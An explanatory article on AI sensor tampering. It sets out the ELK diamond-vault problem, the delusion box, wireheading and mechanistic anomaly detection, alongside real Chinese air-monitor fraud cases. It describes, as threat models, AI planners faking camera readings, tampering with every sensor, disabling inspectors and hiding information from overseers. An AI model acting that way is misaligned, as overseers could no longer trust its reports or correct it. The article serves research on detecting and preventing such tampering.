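# Sensor tampering by AI systems and how it differs from real improvement

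## Three ways to make a reading look better

In AI safety research, sensor tampering means making a measurement look good regardless of whether the thing it measures is good. A thief who tapes a photograph of a full shelf in front of a shop camera has tampered with a sensor, and so has a program that rewrites the test that checks its work. This matters because people judge AI systems largely by reports from instruments, tests and other people. If developers select a system for good reports, they may get one that manipulates the reports instead of doing its task well.

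A *sensor* is anything whose output people use to judge how things stand, such as a camera, a kitchen scale, a software test or a colleague's written account. The *underlying state* is the fact the sensor should show, such as whether a shelf is full. The *overseer* is the person or group who judges the AI from the readings, usually because checking the state directly would take too long or cost too much. An AI can make the readings look better by improving the state, by carrying out a *sensor upgrade* (a change that makes readings follow the state more closely), or by faking them. Only faking them is tampering, though the readings may look the same in all three cases.

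### A search over predicted readings

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out the problem with a deliberately simple design, in which an AI guards a diamond in a vault monitored by a camera. The *predictor*, a learned model, uses the sensor readings so far and a candidate sequence of actions to forecast what the sensors will show if the system carries out those actions. The *planner* searches many candidate plans and selects the one whose forecast looks best.

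Many of the plans are too complicated for a person to follow, so people judge the forecasts instead. Developers then train another model to imitate those judgements, which lets the search cover many more plans than people could review.

R(a) is the set of readings that the predictor forecasts for plan a, and V is the score that the overseer would give those readings. The planner picks the plan with the highest V(R(a)), which doesn't include the underlying state. If one plan keeps the shop's shelf full, another hangs up the photograph, and both lead to the same picture on the monitor, they get the same score. The predictor may well represent the photograph internally, since it needs something like that to get the forecast right, but the planner compares only the forecasts, which are the same for both plans.

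An AI can tamper with sensors without setting out to deceive anyone. When two plans score the same, the choice between them depends on other factors, such as which one the search finds first or which is more likely to succeed. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, the danger arises if tampering is easier than reaching the real goal. The center, which also published the diamond report, warns that if overseers patch each weakness they find in their measurements and run the search again, they may produce systems that work well for a long time and then fail abruptly and catastrophically.

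### One rise in the readings, three causes

An invented example shows how little we can conclude from the readings. An AI runs a cold store, and a detector reports once a day whether the food is at a safe temperature. The temperature is safe on 80% of days, and on those days the detector reads "good" 90% of the time. On unsafe days it mistakenly reads "good" 5% of the time. Overall, it reads "good" on 73% of days (0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.05).

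A month later the share of "good" readings has risen to 79.4%. Better refrigeration could have caused this by keeping the temperature safe on 87.5% of days. A better detector could also have caused it, by reading "good" on 99% of safe days and only 1% of unsafe ones. Or somebody may have tampered with the detector so that it reads "good" on 37% of unsafe days.

| | Days that are safe | "Good" readings on safe days | "Good" readings on unsafe days | "Good" readings overall | "Good" readings that are true |
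|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 90% | 5% | 73% | 98.6% |
| Better refrigeration | 87.5% | 90% | 5% | 79.4% | 99.2% |
| Better detector | 80% | 99% | 1% | 79.4% | 99.7% |
| Faked readings | 80% | 90% | 37% | 79.4% | 90.7% |

The overseer sees only r, the overall share of "good" readings. If p is the share of safe days, h is the rate of "good" readings on safe days and f is the rate on unsafe days, then r = ph + (1 − p)f, which is one equation with three unknowns. Knowing last month's h and f helps only if the overseer can be sure that nobody has changed them since.

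The three methods have very different effects on the people who eat the food. Before any change, unsafe food passes under a "good" reading on 10 days in every 1,000. Better refrigeration cuts that to about 6 days and the better detector cuts it to 2, while faking the reading raises it to 74.

The example also suggests that the further the planner's target exceeds what honest work can easily deliver, the more of the plans that meet it will involve faking. Better refrigeration alone can't raise the readings above 90%, because the old detector misses one safe day in ten. A perfect detector with the old refrigeration stops at 80%, since it truthfully reports every unsafe day. A detector stuck on "good" gives 100% immediately. Perfect refrigeration with a perfect detector would also give 100%, but somebody would have to build both. In practice, how quickly the share of faked plans rises depends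 on how hard the sensor is to fool.

An overseer who suspects tampering can take a thermometer into the cold store on a few random days and compare its readings with the reported ones. In the best-documented human case, a comparison of this kind revealed the tampering.

### Cotton, water and cleaner air

The Chinese government publishes hourly readings from a national network of air-quality stations, which count heavily in the performance appraisals of local environmental officials. In early 2016 Li Sen, who headed the monitoring unit in Xi'an's Chang'an district, stuffed cotton padding into a station's air samplers and had three subordinates do the same. The cotton filtered out particles before they reached the instrument. The district's environmental director had ordered Li "to do whatever it takes to push down pollution readings", according to Caixin's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials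 Faked Xi’an Air Pollution Readings* (2018).

The tampering worked for a while. According to a summary of the court judgment on InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental law, the station's figure for PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) fell from 361 to 213 between 7 and 10 p.m. on 5 March, while the average at nearby stations rose from 316 to 361. The next afternoon the Chang'an figure rose from 188 to 426 within an hour while those at nearby stations barely changed, which is about what one would expect if someone had removed the cotton. The national monitoring centre noticed unusually low figures from the station during an audit on 5 March, but the distorted data still went into the ministry's rankings of 74 cities for the first quarter of 2016. In June 2017 the court sentenced Li, the director and three others to between 15 and 22 months in prison.

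With cotton in place, the reading no longer matches the air at the station. Other officials changed the air around the monitors instead, using mist cannons, truck-mounted machines that spray fine droplets to bring particles out of the air. In Shizuishan, in the northern region of Ningxia, a cannon sprayed for several days in December 2017 around a station on top of the environmental protection bureau's building. The water ran down the walls and froze. *Frozen water offers evidence of deception* (Zheng, 2018) reported that pictures of the ice-covered building spread online. By the end of March, the environment ministry had punished officials over water spraying at nine stations in seven cities, according to *Air quality data faked; officials punished* (Hou, 2018).

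A monitor in a cloud of mist may be working perfectly. It correctly measures cleaner air at its inlet, but that air no longer resembles the air in the rest of the city. The city of Shaoyang, in Hunan province, bought spray trucks to drive around and damp down dust at places such as construction sites, which would have counted as pollution control. Caixin's *What Bad Air?* (2018) recounts that inspectors instead found two drivers concentrating their spraying near two monitoring stations.

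In China, interfering with monitoring is illegal "whether these vehicles were assigned to do it on purpose or not", according to an unnamed monitoring official quoted by the environment ministry (Zheng, 2018, *Cities used cannons to improve air quality data*). Because this rule depends on how the reading was produced and not on the driver's intent, it is a better model for an automated planner, which may have no intent. Fraud has continued despite prosecutions. *China steps up crackdown on fraudulent practices in environmental monitoring* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the environment minister still called cheating by monitoring agencies a serious problem. A national code in force since August bans "altering monitoring conditions" as well as fabricating records.

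Cleaning the air mainly around the monitors is harder to classify than using a water cannon or cleaning the whole city. From 2012 to 2014 the central government automated its stations in three waves, which made it nearly impossible for local governments to alter the data directly. *Effects of Automated Monitoring on Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used satellite estimates of pollution to measure the response. After automation, the air within 3 kilometres of a monitor was 3.2% cleaner relative to unmonitored areas, but the effect on whole cities was small and statistically insignificant. The study also found 121 official documents from 72 cities that set out measures specifically for the areas near monitors, including limits on coal and traffic.

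People who lived near a monitor did get cleaner air from this, but the monitors became less representative of air quality across the city. Yang and colleagues found the widest gaps between monitored and unmonitored areas in cities with a history of manipulating their data. This may be because, when these cities could no longer manipulate the data, they turned to the next easiest way of lowering the numbers.

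The automation was a sensor upgrade that made the readings look worse. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared reported pollution just before and just after each city automated its monitoring. Reported PM10 concentrations jumped by 35% and stayed up. The earlier figures had probably been too low. The same can happen in the cold store. If the temperature were safe on fewer than about 31% of days, the better detector would lower the share of "good" readings, because it would remove more false "good" readings than it would add true ones. A planner that ranks plans by their readings would then rank the upgrade below doing nothing. Upgrades that raise the readings also pose a problem, because they too change how a good reading comes about.

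Beijing is the case of real improvement. The Beijing Municipal Ecology and Environment Bureau's *2025 Report on the State of the Ecology and Environment in Beijing* (2026) puts the city's annual average of PM2.5, the finer particles that do most harm to the lungs, at 27.0 micrograms per cubic metre in 2025, down 69.8% since 2013. District averages ran from 22.7 to 30.8, so the improvement was not confined to a few neighbourhoods. The Xi'an case is a reason to check official figures against an outside source. *China’s air quality policies have swiftly reduced pollution, improved life expectancy* (2025), from the University of Chicago's Air Quality Life Index (AQLI), reports a fall of 55.2% in Beijing over ten years. The two figures cover different periods and need not match, but both are far too large to be explained by a few spray trucks.

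### What the reading was for

Sensor tampering is one form of *reward hacking*, which means scoring well without doing the intended task. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects firsthand accounts of many varieties of reward hacking. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes gaming a badly written scoring rule from reward tampering, in which the system interferes with the scoring process itself. Sensor tampering is what the paper calls "RF-input tampering", or corrupting the information that the scoring rule receives about the world. The benchmark *RH-Detect* (2026) uses "reward tampering" more narrowly, only for changes to the mechanism that computes the score, such as overwriting a grading function so that it always returns a pass.

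All of these definitions depend on the word "intended". Armstrong (2019), in *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder*, shows why this matters. ("Wireheading" is an older word for seizing control of one's own reward, after the idea of a wire into the brain's pleasure centre.) In his example, a person presses a button if an AI seems to behave well, and the AI's reward depends entirely on the press. The AI tricks the person into pressing it. This looks like cheating, because the press was meant to show whether the AI had behaved well. But if the person is a meddling government inspector, and the developers only want the button pressed so that the inspector will go away, the trick achieves exactly what they intended. The software and the behaviour are identical in both cases. Armstrong concludes that there is no such thing as wireheading in itself, "only wireheading relative to some desired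 ideal goal".

Armstrong also considers a case closer to the air monitors, in which an AI controls the weather and is rewarded for raising air pressure. If it sets every barometer in the world to read high, it is cheating, much like the officials with the cotton. If it builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in air, each barometer gives a true reading of the air around it, but Armstrong still calls this cheating, as with the water cannon. If it fills the whole atmosphere with carbon dioxide, pressure really does rise. The result would be a disaster, but Armstrong does not class it as wireheading, because the AI has changed air pressure on the scale people cared about.

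The small domes were clearly cheating. If they grew until they merged into a single dome around the planet, this would clearly no longer be cheating, though no particular size marks the change. Armstrong's test is whether the AI has taken over a measurement channel much smaller than the thing it measures, and "much smaller" is a matter of degree. The 3-kilometre zones of cleaner air around Chinese monitors fall somewhere between these extremes.

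Some cases are borderline, but putting cotton in a sampler is clearly tampering on any sensible view of what the station was for. The borderline cases do mean that nobody can identify tampering from the physical act alone, because it also depends on the purpose of the measurement. The water cannon at the Shizuishan bureau, for example, would have been the right tool if the ministry had wanted clean air only on the bureau's roof.

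## The diamond vault and the faked camera

The camera in the vault that Christiano and colleagues imagined has a clear purpose. The owner wants the diamond to stay in the room and looks at the picture to check that it has. The case is hard because the AI that guards the diamond picks its plans by the picture they will produce, and the owner can't understand the plans.

### How a faked picture wins

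The building, called the SmartVault, has many sensors and actuators (locks, motors and other devices that act on the room). Used in the right combinations, these could stop even very sophisticated burglars. The owner doesn't know the right combinations, so the planner searches for them and carries out the sequence of actions whose forecast video looks best. This lets people use plans they could never have thought of, but the planner can also choose a plan that fakes the camera's picture.

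Suppose the best honest defence keeps the diamond safe 95 times in 100, so the forecast for that plan includes a 5% chance of an empty pedestal. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) illustrates the problem with another plan, in which a thief takes the diamond after a screen has gone up in front of the camera. If the screen plays a film of the undisturbed room, the camera might show a diamond 99 times in 100, because nothing that happens to the real diamond affects the film. The planner picks the plan with the screen because the camera is more likely to show a diamond.

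The AI could get the same picture in many other ways. It might swap the diamond for a replica. Christiano and colleagues list several more for a camera that is supposed to show people living well: the recorded data may not come from the camera, the camera may be pointing at a moving picture, or the figures in front of it may be automata or actors whose job is to look happy.

One defence is to install more cameras, perhaps so many watching each other that nothing could tamper with all of them at once. Christiano and colleagues think independent sensors are worth having but don't want to depend on them, because a sufficiently capable system might still get around them. It also seems dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that guards it. Sending a person to check has the same problem, since an inspector is another sensor. In the worst case they consider, the AI incapacitates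 the inspector and writes the report itself.

Developers could also choose not to plan in this way. *Conditioning Predictive Models* looks for safer uses of a predictor, and accepts that planning directly with one would probably require some access to the information it holds. Christiano and colleagues fear that if such planning works very well, somebody will do it anyway.

### What the predictor "knows"

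The predictor has to account for the screen to forecast that the camera will still show a diamond after the thief has left. In this sense it has information about the tampering, although the forecast video shows no sign of it.

Christiano and colleagues don't formally define knowledge. They look for informal signs of it, such as a feature of the computation that reliably correlates with the fact in question and makes the forecasts more accurate. They also keep to blatant cases, like a thief who swaps the diamond for a fake and runs. They set aside puzzles about what counts as the same diamond, such as whether it is still the same one after someone replaces its atoms one by one over many years.

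If the overseer could ask the predictor whether the diamond is still on the pedestal and get an honest "no", the overseer could reject the plan without understanding how the screen worked or what the AI was trying to do. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report information that it has but that its visible outputs don't show.

The natural approach is to train the predictor to answer questions. Developers add a *reporter*, an extra part that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers in words. During training, they let a weak AI run the vault so that people can tell from the video what is happening, even when the AI occasionally makes a clumsy attempt at tampering. People write down the correct answers, and training adjusts the reporter until its answers match. The developers hope the reporter will keep answering honestly when a stronger AI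 makes plans that nobody can follow.

### Two reporters with the same marks

That hope can fail even if every answer in the training set is correct. To show how, Christiano and colleagues picture both the predictor and the human as reasoning with a *Bayes net*, a network in which each node stands for a fact and each arrow for one fact's influence on another. Each node has a probability for each of its possible values, given the values of the nodes that point to it, so anyone who observes some nodes can in principle work out the probabilities for the rest.

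The two networks may look different. The human's might have a node for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's might have a node for every point in space, recording what is there. Both include the actions and the video.

A *direct translator* is a reporter that converts the predictor's nodes into the human's, so it gives the answer that the human should believe. It searches the points in space until it finds the diamond, and sets the human's node to "in a robber's pack" if that is where the diamond is. A *human simulator* takes only the actions and the video, including its forecast part, from the predictor. It feeds these into the human's network and reports what a person would conclude from them.

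The translator's answer is some function T(z), where z is the state of the predictor's whole network. The simulator's answer is H(v, a), where v is the video and a is the actions. The people who write the training answers also have only the video and the actions, so their answer is H(v, a) too, and the simulator matches it every time. The translator matches wherever the people were right, so if they were always right, the two reporters have the same training score.

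| What happens | What the video shows | Person watching | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | A diamond | "Safe" | "Safe" | "Safe" |
| A clumsy theft | The theft | "Gone" | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| A theft behind a perfect screen | A diamond | "Safe" | "Gone" | "Safe" |

The translator and the simulator give different answers only when the screen is perfect, and the developers leave such cases out of the training set because nobody could label them reliably. Including them would make matters worse, because people would label them "safe" and training would count the translator's honest answer as a mistake. If 1,000 training answers included 10 such errors, the simulator would match all 1,000 labels and the translator would match 990.

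*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns this argument into theorems about any evaluator, human or not. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a system can learn to predict, every system that does as well as possible on the training objective, under all conditions, simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator. The title is stronger than the result, which covers only training methods that do not favor any one of the systems that perform equally well in training. The theorems do not rule out methods that look inside the system, and they do not estimate how often training would go wrong.

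*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment with mixed results. A language model checked one-digit additions and was rewarded for agreeing with the user, even when the user was wrong. After ordinary training on this faulty reward, the model wrongly approved sums at a rate of 47.9%, about the same as before training. In other runs, each question came with a label stating how suggestible the grader was. The researchers then tested those models with a label they had never used in training, for a grader who was not suggestible at all, and the rate fell to 21.6% on average. In six of the nine runs the model learned to follow the label, and in three it did not. Because anyone can check a one-digit sum, the experiment doesn't show what would happen with questions that nobody can check.

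### Attempts to favour the translator

One way to get better training answers is to have a trusted person run the vault and try to fool the people watching. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. The operator writes the training answer, so a reporter that imitates the observer gets it wrong. But a reporter could imitate a more thorough observer who checks all 100, and it would match the training answers while still missing an attack that exploited a fact about transistors that no human knows.

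Preferring simple reporters might also help, because a simulator must contain a whole model of human reasoning, while a translator needs only something like a dictionary. But the dictionary grows with the predictor's network and the model of human reasoning does not, so the simulator could be simpler if the predictor is large enough.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better ideas, and its *ELK prize results* reports that it received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. One winning idea starts from a thief who takes a second to put a screen in front of the camera. Each attempt takes half as long as the last, until on the tenth the screen goes up between two frames of the video. The world hardly changes between the ninth and tenth attempts, and the translator reports a theft both times, but the simulator switches from "gone" to "safe". So perhaps training should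 penalise a reporter whose answers jump when the predictor's internal state has barely changed.

The center's counterexample is a predictor that stores its picture of the world as sentences. Inserting "not" barely changes a sentence but reverses its meaning, so an honest translator's answers would also change abruptly.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) proposed training a predictor on statements that separate "someone said X" from "X is true". Developers could then ask about X itself instead of about what a person would say. Bengio and colleagues assume that training will favour facts over imitation, because a single fact can explain what many different people say. They acknowledge that this only partly solves the problem, since the system might have beliefs that it never expresses in words.

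### More sensors, real and imagined

These exchanges follow the rules of a game that Christiano and colleagues devised, in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" tries to describe a situation where it would fail. Any coherent story of failure defeats the method, even an unlikely one. They chose such strict rules because a method that works for AI of roughly human ability might break down soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another. A counterexample shows that a method could fail, but not how likely that is. Christiano put the chance that ELK has any solution by this standard at perhaps 50%.

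In the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, Christiano applied the same standard to remedies that rely on extra sensors and experiments. He accepted that these remedies might work in practice, writing, "I'm only claiming that these failures are possible".

One of these remedies is to hold out some sensors. The developers install a second set, such as microphones or seismographs, and never have the predictor forecast their readings. Only the people who write the training answers see those readings, which may help them catch tampering that the camera missed. Christiano worries that training would just produce a better-informed human simulator, which guesses the readings of all the sensors and reports what a person would conclude from them. The planner would then gain by fooling the extra sensors too.

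The simulator wouldn't need to know exactly which sensors exist, because it could allow for one more when in doubt. Even if developers tried to keep every trace of the extra sensors out of the training data, a model that knows much about people would know that they have microphones.

Developers could also ask about sensors they never install. They would place many kinds of real sensors at random and train a model, which Christiano calls Predict+, to predict a sensor's reading from its description. Then they could describe an imaginary sensor behind the pedestal and ask what it would show. But every description in the training data belonged to a real sensor. If the model can distinguish the imaginary sensor from real ones, it may treat the description as evidence that someone entered something odd in the records, and predict what usually follows from that.

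Even a perfect Predict+ might not help. In Christiano's extreme case, the AI has secretly built tiny machines that replace the objects in the room with imitations. If somebody breaks an egg, the machines make the cracking sound and produce a yolk. A more realistic AI might search for sensors and tamper with each one it finds. If someone had installed the imaginary sensor, the AI would have found it and tampered with it too, so the correct answer to "what would this sensor have shown?" may be the faked reading.

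### When every later observation is faked too

The overseer could investigate afterwards instead of placing sensors beforehand. If the diamond appears to be safe, a second AI might propose an experiment to prove otherwise, for example by explaining how to build an X-ray machine that would show that the room is empty. The overseer still has to carry out the experiment and read the result, and the first AI may have tampered with the instruments needed for either step.

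Christiano compares this to the *delusion box*, which Ring and Orseau (2011) introduced in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. The box sits between an agent and the rest of the world, applies some function to each observation, and passes only the result to the agent. At first the function leaves everything unchanged, but the agent can reprogram it at every step. Everitt and colleagues imagine a simple, related case in which a self-driving car finds a bug that makes its GPS receiver show it at its destination, and stops driving.

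Ring and Orseau considered four idealised agents with unlimited computing power. The reward-seeking agent sets its reward signal to the maximum. The agent whose goal is a certain pattern of observations feeds itself that pattern, and the agent that tries to predict its observations makes them predictable. Only the knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing about the world from observations it has written itself.

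They give a threshold for when the reward-seeking agent will use the box. Let p be the agent's estimate of the probability that the box exists, and let m be the average reward it expects without using the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least p, since the agent gets the full reward of 1 if the box exists. Not using it is worth at most pm + (1 − p), which assumes full reward if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box if p exceeds pm + (1 − p), or equivalently 1/(2 − m). If m is 0.5, p must exceed about 67%, and if m is 0.9, p must exceed about 91%.

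A higher reward for honest behavior raises the threshold, but the threshold stays below 1 as long as m does. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) points out that an agent can bring p arbitrarily close to 1 by exploring, and that Ring and Orseau's arguments are not complete proofs.

Ring and Orseau's agent fools itself. In the vault, the box would stand between the room and the overseer, where it would falsify the camera's picture, the X-ray image and the result of any check on the X-ray machine. Christiano argues that running experiments through the AI's own sensors may not prevent this. An AI that blinded those sensors would also blind itself, but it may have built other tools to act with. It could also keep its sensors useful while making their output look harmless, for instance by hiding the real information in fine details of an innocent-looking video.

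### How heavy tampering can look safest

Another problem is that an experiment designed by an AI may itself tamper with the sensors. An AI that can make any room look suspicious gives no information by doing so. The overseer might fix this by counting actions, on the theory that exposing tampering that has already happened should take fewer actions than staging it from scratch. The overseer would then suspect the vault if a short sequence of actions could make something look wrong.

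In Christiano's counterexample, the overseer needs N steps to expose 10N + 100 steps of tampering. With N = 10, the overseer needs only 10 steps to expose 200 steps of tampering, so the test works. With N = 100, the AI tampers for 1,100 steps and the overseer needs 100 to expose it.

By the same formula, even the slightest tampering takes about 100 steps, so making an untouched vault look suspicious would take roughly that long. At 1,100 steps, the tampered vault therefore looks about as safe as the untouched one. Christiano describes the tampered vault as already looking safer, but by this formula that becomes clearly true only with somewhat more tampering.

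| Steps the AI has spent tampering | Steps needed to make something look wrong | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 100, by tampering from scratch | Honest vault, for comparison |
| 200 | 10 | Looks suspicious |
| 1,100 | 100 | Looks about as safe as the honest vault |
| 2,100 | 200 | Looks safer than the honest vault |

The example also requires the existing fakery to hide any new tampering, which an AI that controls everything the overseer sees could arrange. Otherwise, about 100 steps would be enough to make any vault look wrong, and a tampered vault could at best equal an honest one. The number 10 in the formula isn't essential, because if the number of steps needed to undo the work keeps growing with the amount of work, it will eventually exceed 100. The test fails because it measures how hard the picture of the diamond is to disturb, regardless of the mechanism that produced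 it.

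## A wall, or two switched-on sensors

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* means flagging cases where a model produces a familiar output by an unfamiliar mechanism. The *mechanism* is the chain of causes, as the model represents it, that leads to a reading. In the vault, the familiar output is a forecast that the camera will show a diamond, and the question is whether the predictor makes this forecast because the diamond will be there. Mark Xu, who helped devise the vault scenario, explained the approach in 2023 on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast about AI safety research. He used a small example with five levers.

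### Five levers at a dollar each

A robber is coming for the diamond, which never happened during training. Pulling levers 1, 2 and 3 builds a wall that stops the robber. Lever 4 switches on the first of the vault's two sensors and lever 5 switches on the second, whether or not the diamond is still there. Each lever costs $1.

| Levers pulled | Cost | Diamond | Sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | Stolen | Both off |
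| 4 | $1 | Stolen | One on |
| 4 and 5 | $2 | Stolen | Both on |
| 1, 2 and 3 | $3 | Safe | Both on |
| All five | $5 | Safe | Both on |

The easiest way to turn both sensors on is to pull levers 4 and 5 and let the robber take the diamond. Of the 32 possible lever settings, 11 turn both sensors on, and the diamond is safe in only four of those. Even a search that tried settings at random and stopped once both sensors were on would fake the readings about 64% of the time.

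Ordinary anomaly detection doesn't help here. A widget factory may be unable to define a bad widget, but if the average widget is good, it can measure each one and reject any that lie several standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. The baseline for the vault is the *clean set*, a collection of past situations in which the developers know that good readings were true. The clean set contains no walls and no switched-on sensors, so a detector that flags everything new will flag both plans, and the AI can then do nothing about the robber.

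Looking at mechanisms changes which cases count as new. An AI that learned to add during training may later meet larger numbers than it saw there, but if it adds them by the same procedure, Xu wouldn't want the detector to flag it. A case that looks familiar can also count as new. Filan described an AI that checks the date every day and behaves well until day 50, when it tries to take over the world. If training ends on day 40, the AI will have behaved well throughout. But any full explanation of that good behavior has to include that the check always found the date to be earlier than day 50, which stops being true on day 50. However, a harmless check on the year would also give the same answer throughout training, and would set off a false alarm on New Year's Day.

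Such alarms may be tolerable if new cases come from the same source as the clean set. Suppose the clean set has a million cases. A harmless mechanism that occurs much more often than once in a million cases would probably have turned up already, so Xu expects a false-alarm rate of around one in a million. People could inspect each flagged case and add harmless mechanisms to an approved list. The one-in-a-million estimate only holds if there aren't too many harmless mechanisms. If there were a billion, all equally common, a million cases could include at most 0.1% of them, and nearly every new case would set off an alarm.

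The robber is harder to deal with, because the AI has to do something it has never done. Building a wall is a new mechanism for keeping a diamond safe, just as pulling levers 4 and 5 is a new mechanism for turning on sensors. Even a detector that examined the whole chain of causes would flag both.

### The normal reason, and any reason

Xu's answer is to require that the diamond appear on camera "for the normal reason" but let it be in the vault "for any reason". The normal reason is the mechanism that produced good readings in situations known to be free of tampering. In one of Filan's examples, the devil appears and the AI can keep the diamond only by playing chess. The AI has never protected anything that way before, but the owner doesn't care how the diamond stayed in the vault, as long as the camera shows a diamond because there is one.

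In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Christiano described what a normal reason might look like. A picture of a diamond is a very specific pattern of millions of pixels that stays consistent across several camera angles and from one moment to the next. Something in the predictor must account for such an unlikely pattern. If the predictor works like a simulation of physics, the explanation might be that cameras pick up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms.

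If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture doesn't change, but the explanation no longer applies because the arrangement of atoms wasn't stable. Christiano thinks this would be true even if the fake matched the diamond atom for atom. Normally the atoms stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but here an enormous disturbance happened to leave an identical arrangement. He suggests that if a robber somehow kept the diamond on camera for the normal reason, it would be plausible to define whatever the robber did as "not stealing the diamond".

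The detector would examine the predictor's forecast before anyone carries out the plan. It could ignore how the planner came up with the plan and examine only why the forecast looks good. This assumes the predictor is honestly trying to forecast the sensor readings, which Xu calls unrealistic in many cases but useful for a first example.

The overseer still has to decide where in the causal chain to be strict. The wall stops the robber, so the diamond stays, so the camera shows it. The overseer wants to accept any cause of the diamond staying, but only the usual cause of the camera showing it. Christiano sees no way to do this with a single camera, because nothing about the reading marks the point in the chain where the diamond comes in. A second sensor might help mark that point.

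### One diamond, two sensors

Suppose one sensor is a camera, the other is a scale, and the diamond is present in half of the clean set. Each sensor is then on about half the time. If they were independent, both would be on 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5). Instead, both are on 50% of the time because the diamond is a common cause that turns on both. The explanation has to account for the extra 25 percentage points.

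Sensors also misfire. Suppose that when there is no diamond, each sensor comes on by mistake once in 1,000 cases, independently of the other. Both will then misfire in one of every million such cases. Since the diamond is present half the time, joint misfires also make up about one in a million of the cases in which both sensors are on.

An explanation of the clean set can therefore include the assumption that misfires never coincide and still cover 99.9999% of the cases in which both sensors are on. Xu would ask it to cover about 99.9% of the variation in the model's behaviour, so it passes easily. But levers 4 and 5 make misfires coincide, and the explanation then fails completely. Xu would be suspicious of any case like this, where an assumption takes almost nothing away from the explanation's coverage of the clean set but makes it impossible to explain what happened.

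By itself, this reasoning would flag the wall too. No wall was built in the clean set, so an explanation can leave out walls and still cover that set just as well, but it then fails to explain why the sensors are on after the AI builds one. To prevent this, Xu requires the explanation to account for each sensor separately in the new case, by any mechanism. The test is then whether it must also account for both being on together.

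With the wall, the camera's and scale's readings can each be explained only by the wall stopping the robber and the diamond staying. The explanation of the clean set already has to include the fact that a diamond turns both sensors on together, so it has to predict both readings here too, and the plan passes. With levers 4 and 5, one lever can explain the camera's reading and the other can explain the scale's. The clean set can be explained without including the possibility of both happening at once, so the explanation can leave that out, and the detector flags the plan.

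Christiano's version uses a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. It shows which links an explanation would keep if it accounted for as little of the agreement between the sensors as the rules allow.

| Link | Kept or dropped | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A clever defence keeps the diamond safe | Kept | Needed to explain each reading after a defence |
| A safe diamond makes each sensor look good | Kept | Needed to explain each reading after a defence |
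| The diamond's safety makes the two sensors agree | Kept | Explains nearly all the agreement in the clean set |
| Tampering makes each sensor look good | Kept | Needed to explain each reading after tampering |
| Tampering makes the two sensors agree | Dropped | Explains almost none of the agreement in the clean set |

This seems to defy logic, since if the camera is on and the scale is on, then both are on. Xu admitted that it sounds absurd. It makes sense only if an explanation is something like a list of the relationships someone has chosen to track, with everything else treated as unrelated. Such a list need not include every consequence of the facts in it.

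Filan also objected that the AI might have wanted both sensors on and be good at getting what it wants. Its intention would then be a common cause of both readings, much as the diamond was. Xu replied that wanting something doesn't make it happen, so an explanation must still describe what the plan did to each sensor, but he wasn't sure how well this answer held up. Christiano's table of links suggests a partial reply, since it already treats "tampering" as a single cause. Tampering that has a single cause can still fail the test if that cause explains hardly any of the agreement in the clean set.

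That proviso matters if the AI was trying to make the sensors look good throughout training. Xu asked how anyone would then know that the clean set was clean. One idea was to start with an untrained system, whose random actions could hardly amount to a coordinated attack on the sensors, and check whether later versions get their good readings for the same reason. He said he didn't quite know how this would work.

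The test may also be too strict. Pulling all five levers keeps the diamond safe, but an explanation could attribute the readings to levers 4 and 5, leave out the wall, and so fail to predict that both sensors would be on. The detector would then flag a plan that protects the diamond only because it also interferes with the sensors.

### How much an explanation may leave out

A trained model is unlikely to contain a single explanation for why the diamond looks safe. In the appendix to his 2022 article, Christiano supposes that there are N reasons, and that reason k makes the diamond look safe with probability p_k on the training distribution. Some of these reasons may be bad, such as tampering or a swapped diamond, but the developers don't know which. If they prepared the training data carefully, they may be confident that the bad reasons together make up less than some small share of the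 total, which he calls ε.

Any set S of reasons that covers at least 1 − ε of the total could then be the complete set of good ones. Christiano calls such a set "plausibly good". In symbols, the sum of p_k over the reasons in S must be at least (1 − ε)(p_1 + … + p_N). The rule tests a new plan against the plausibly good set that explains the least of the plan's good forecast. If that set fails to explain the forecast, the planner has to avoid the plan.

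In an invented example, nobody tried to steal the diamond in 95% of the cases where it looks safe, a lock stopped the thief in 4.9%, a guard dog did so in 0.09%, and somebody tampered with the sensors in 0.01%. Tampering can have a small probability even if it never occurred in the examples the developers collected. The choice of ε determines which of these reasons an explanation can leave out.

| ε | Reasons that a qualifying set can leave out | Result |
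|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | None | The rule accepts tampering as normal |
| 0.02% | Tampering | The rule flags tampering and nothing else |
| 0.2% | Tampering, the dog | The rule also flags the dog |
| 6% | Tampering, the dog, the lock | The rule flags everything except a day without thieves |

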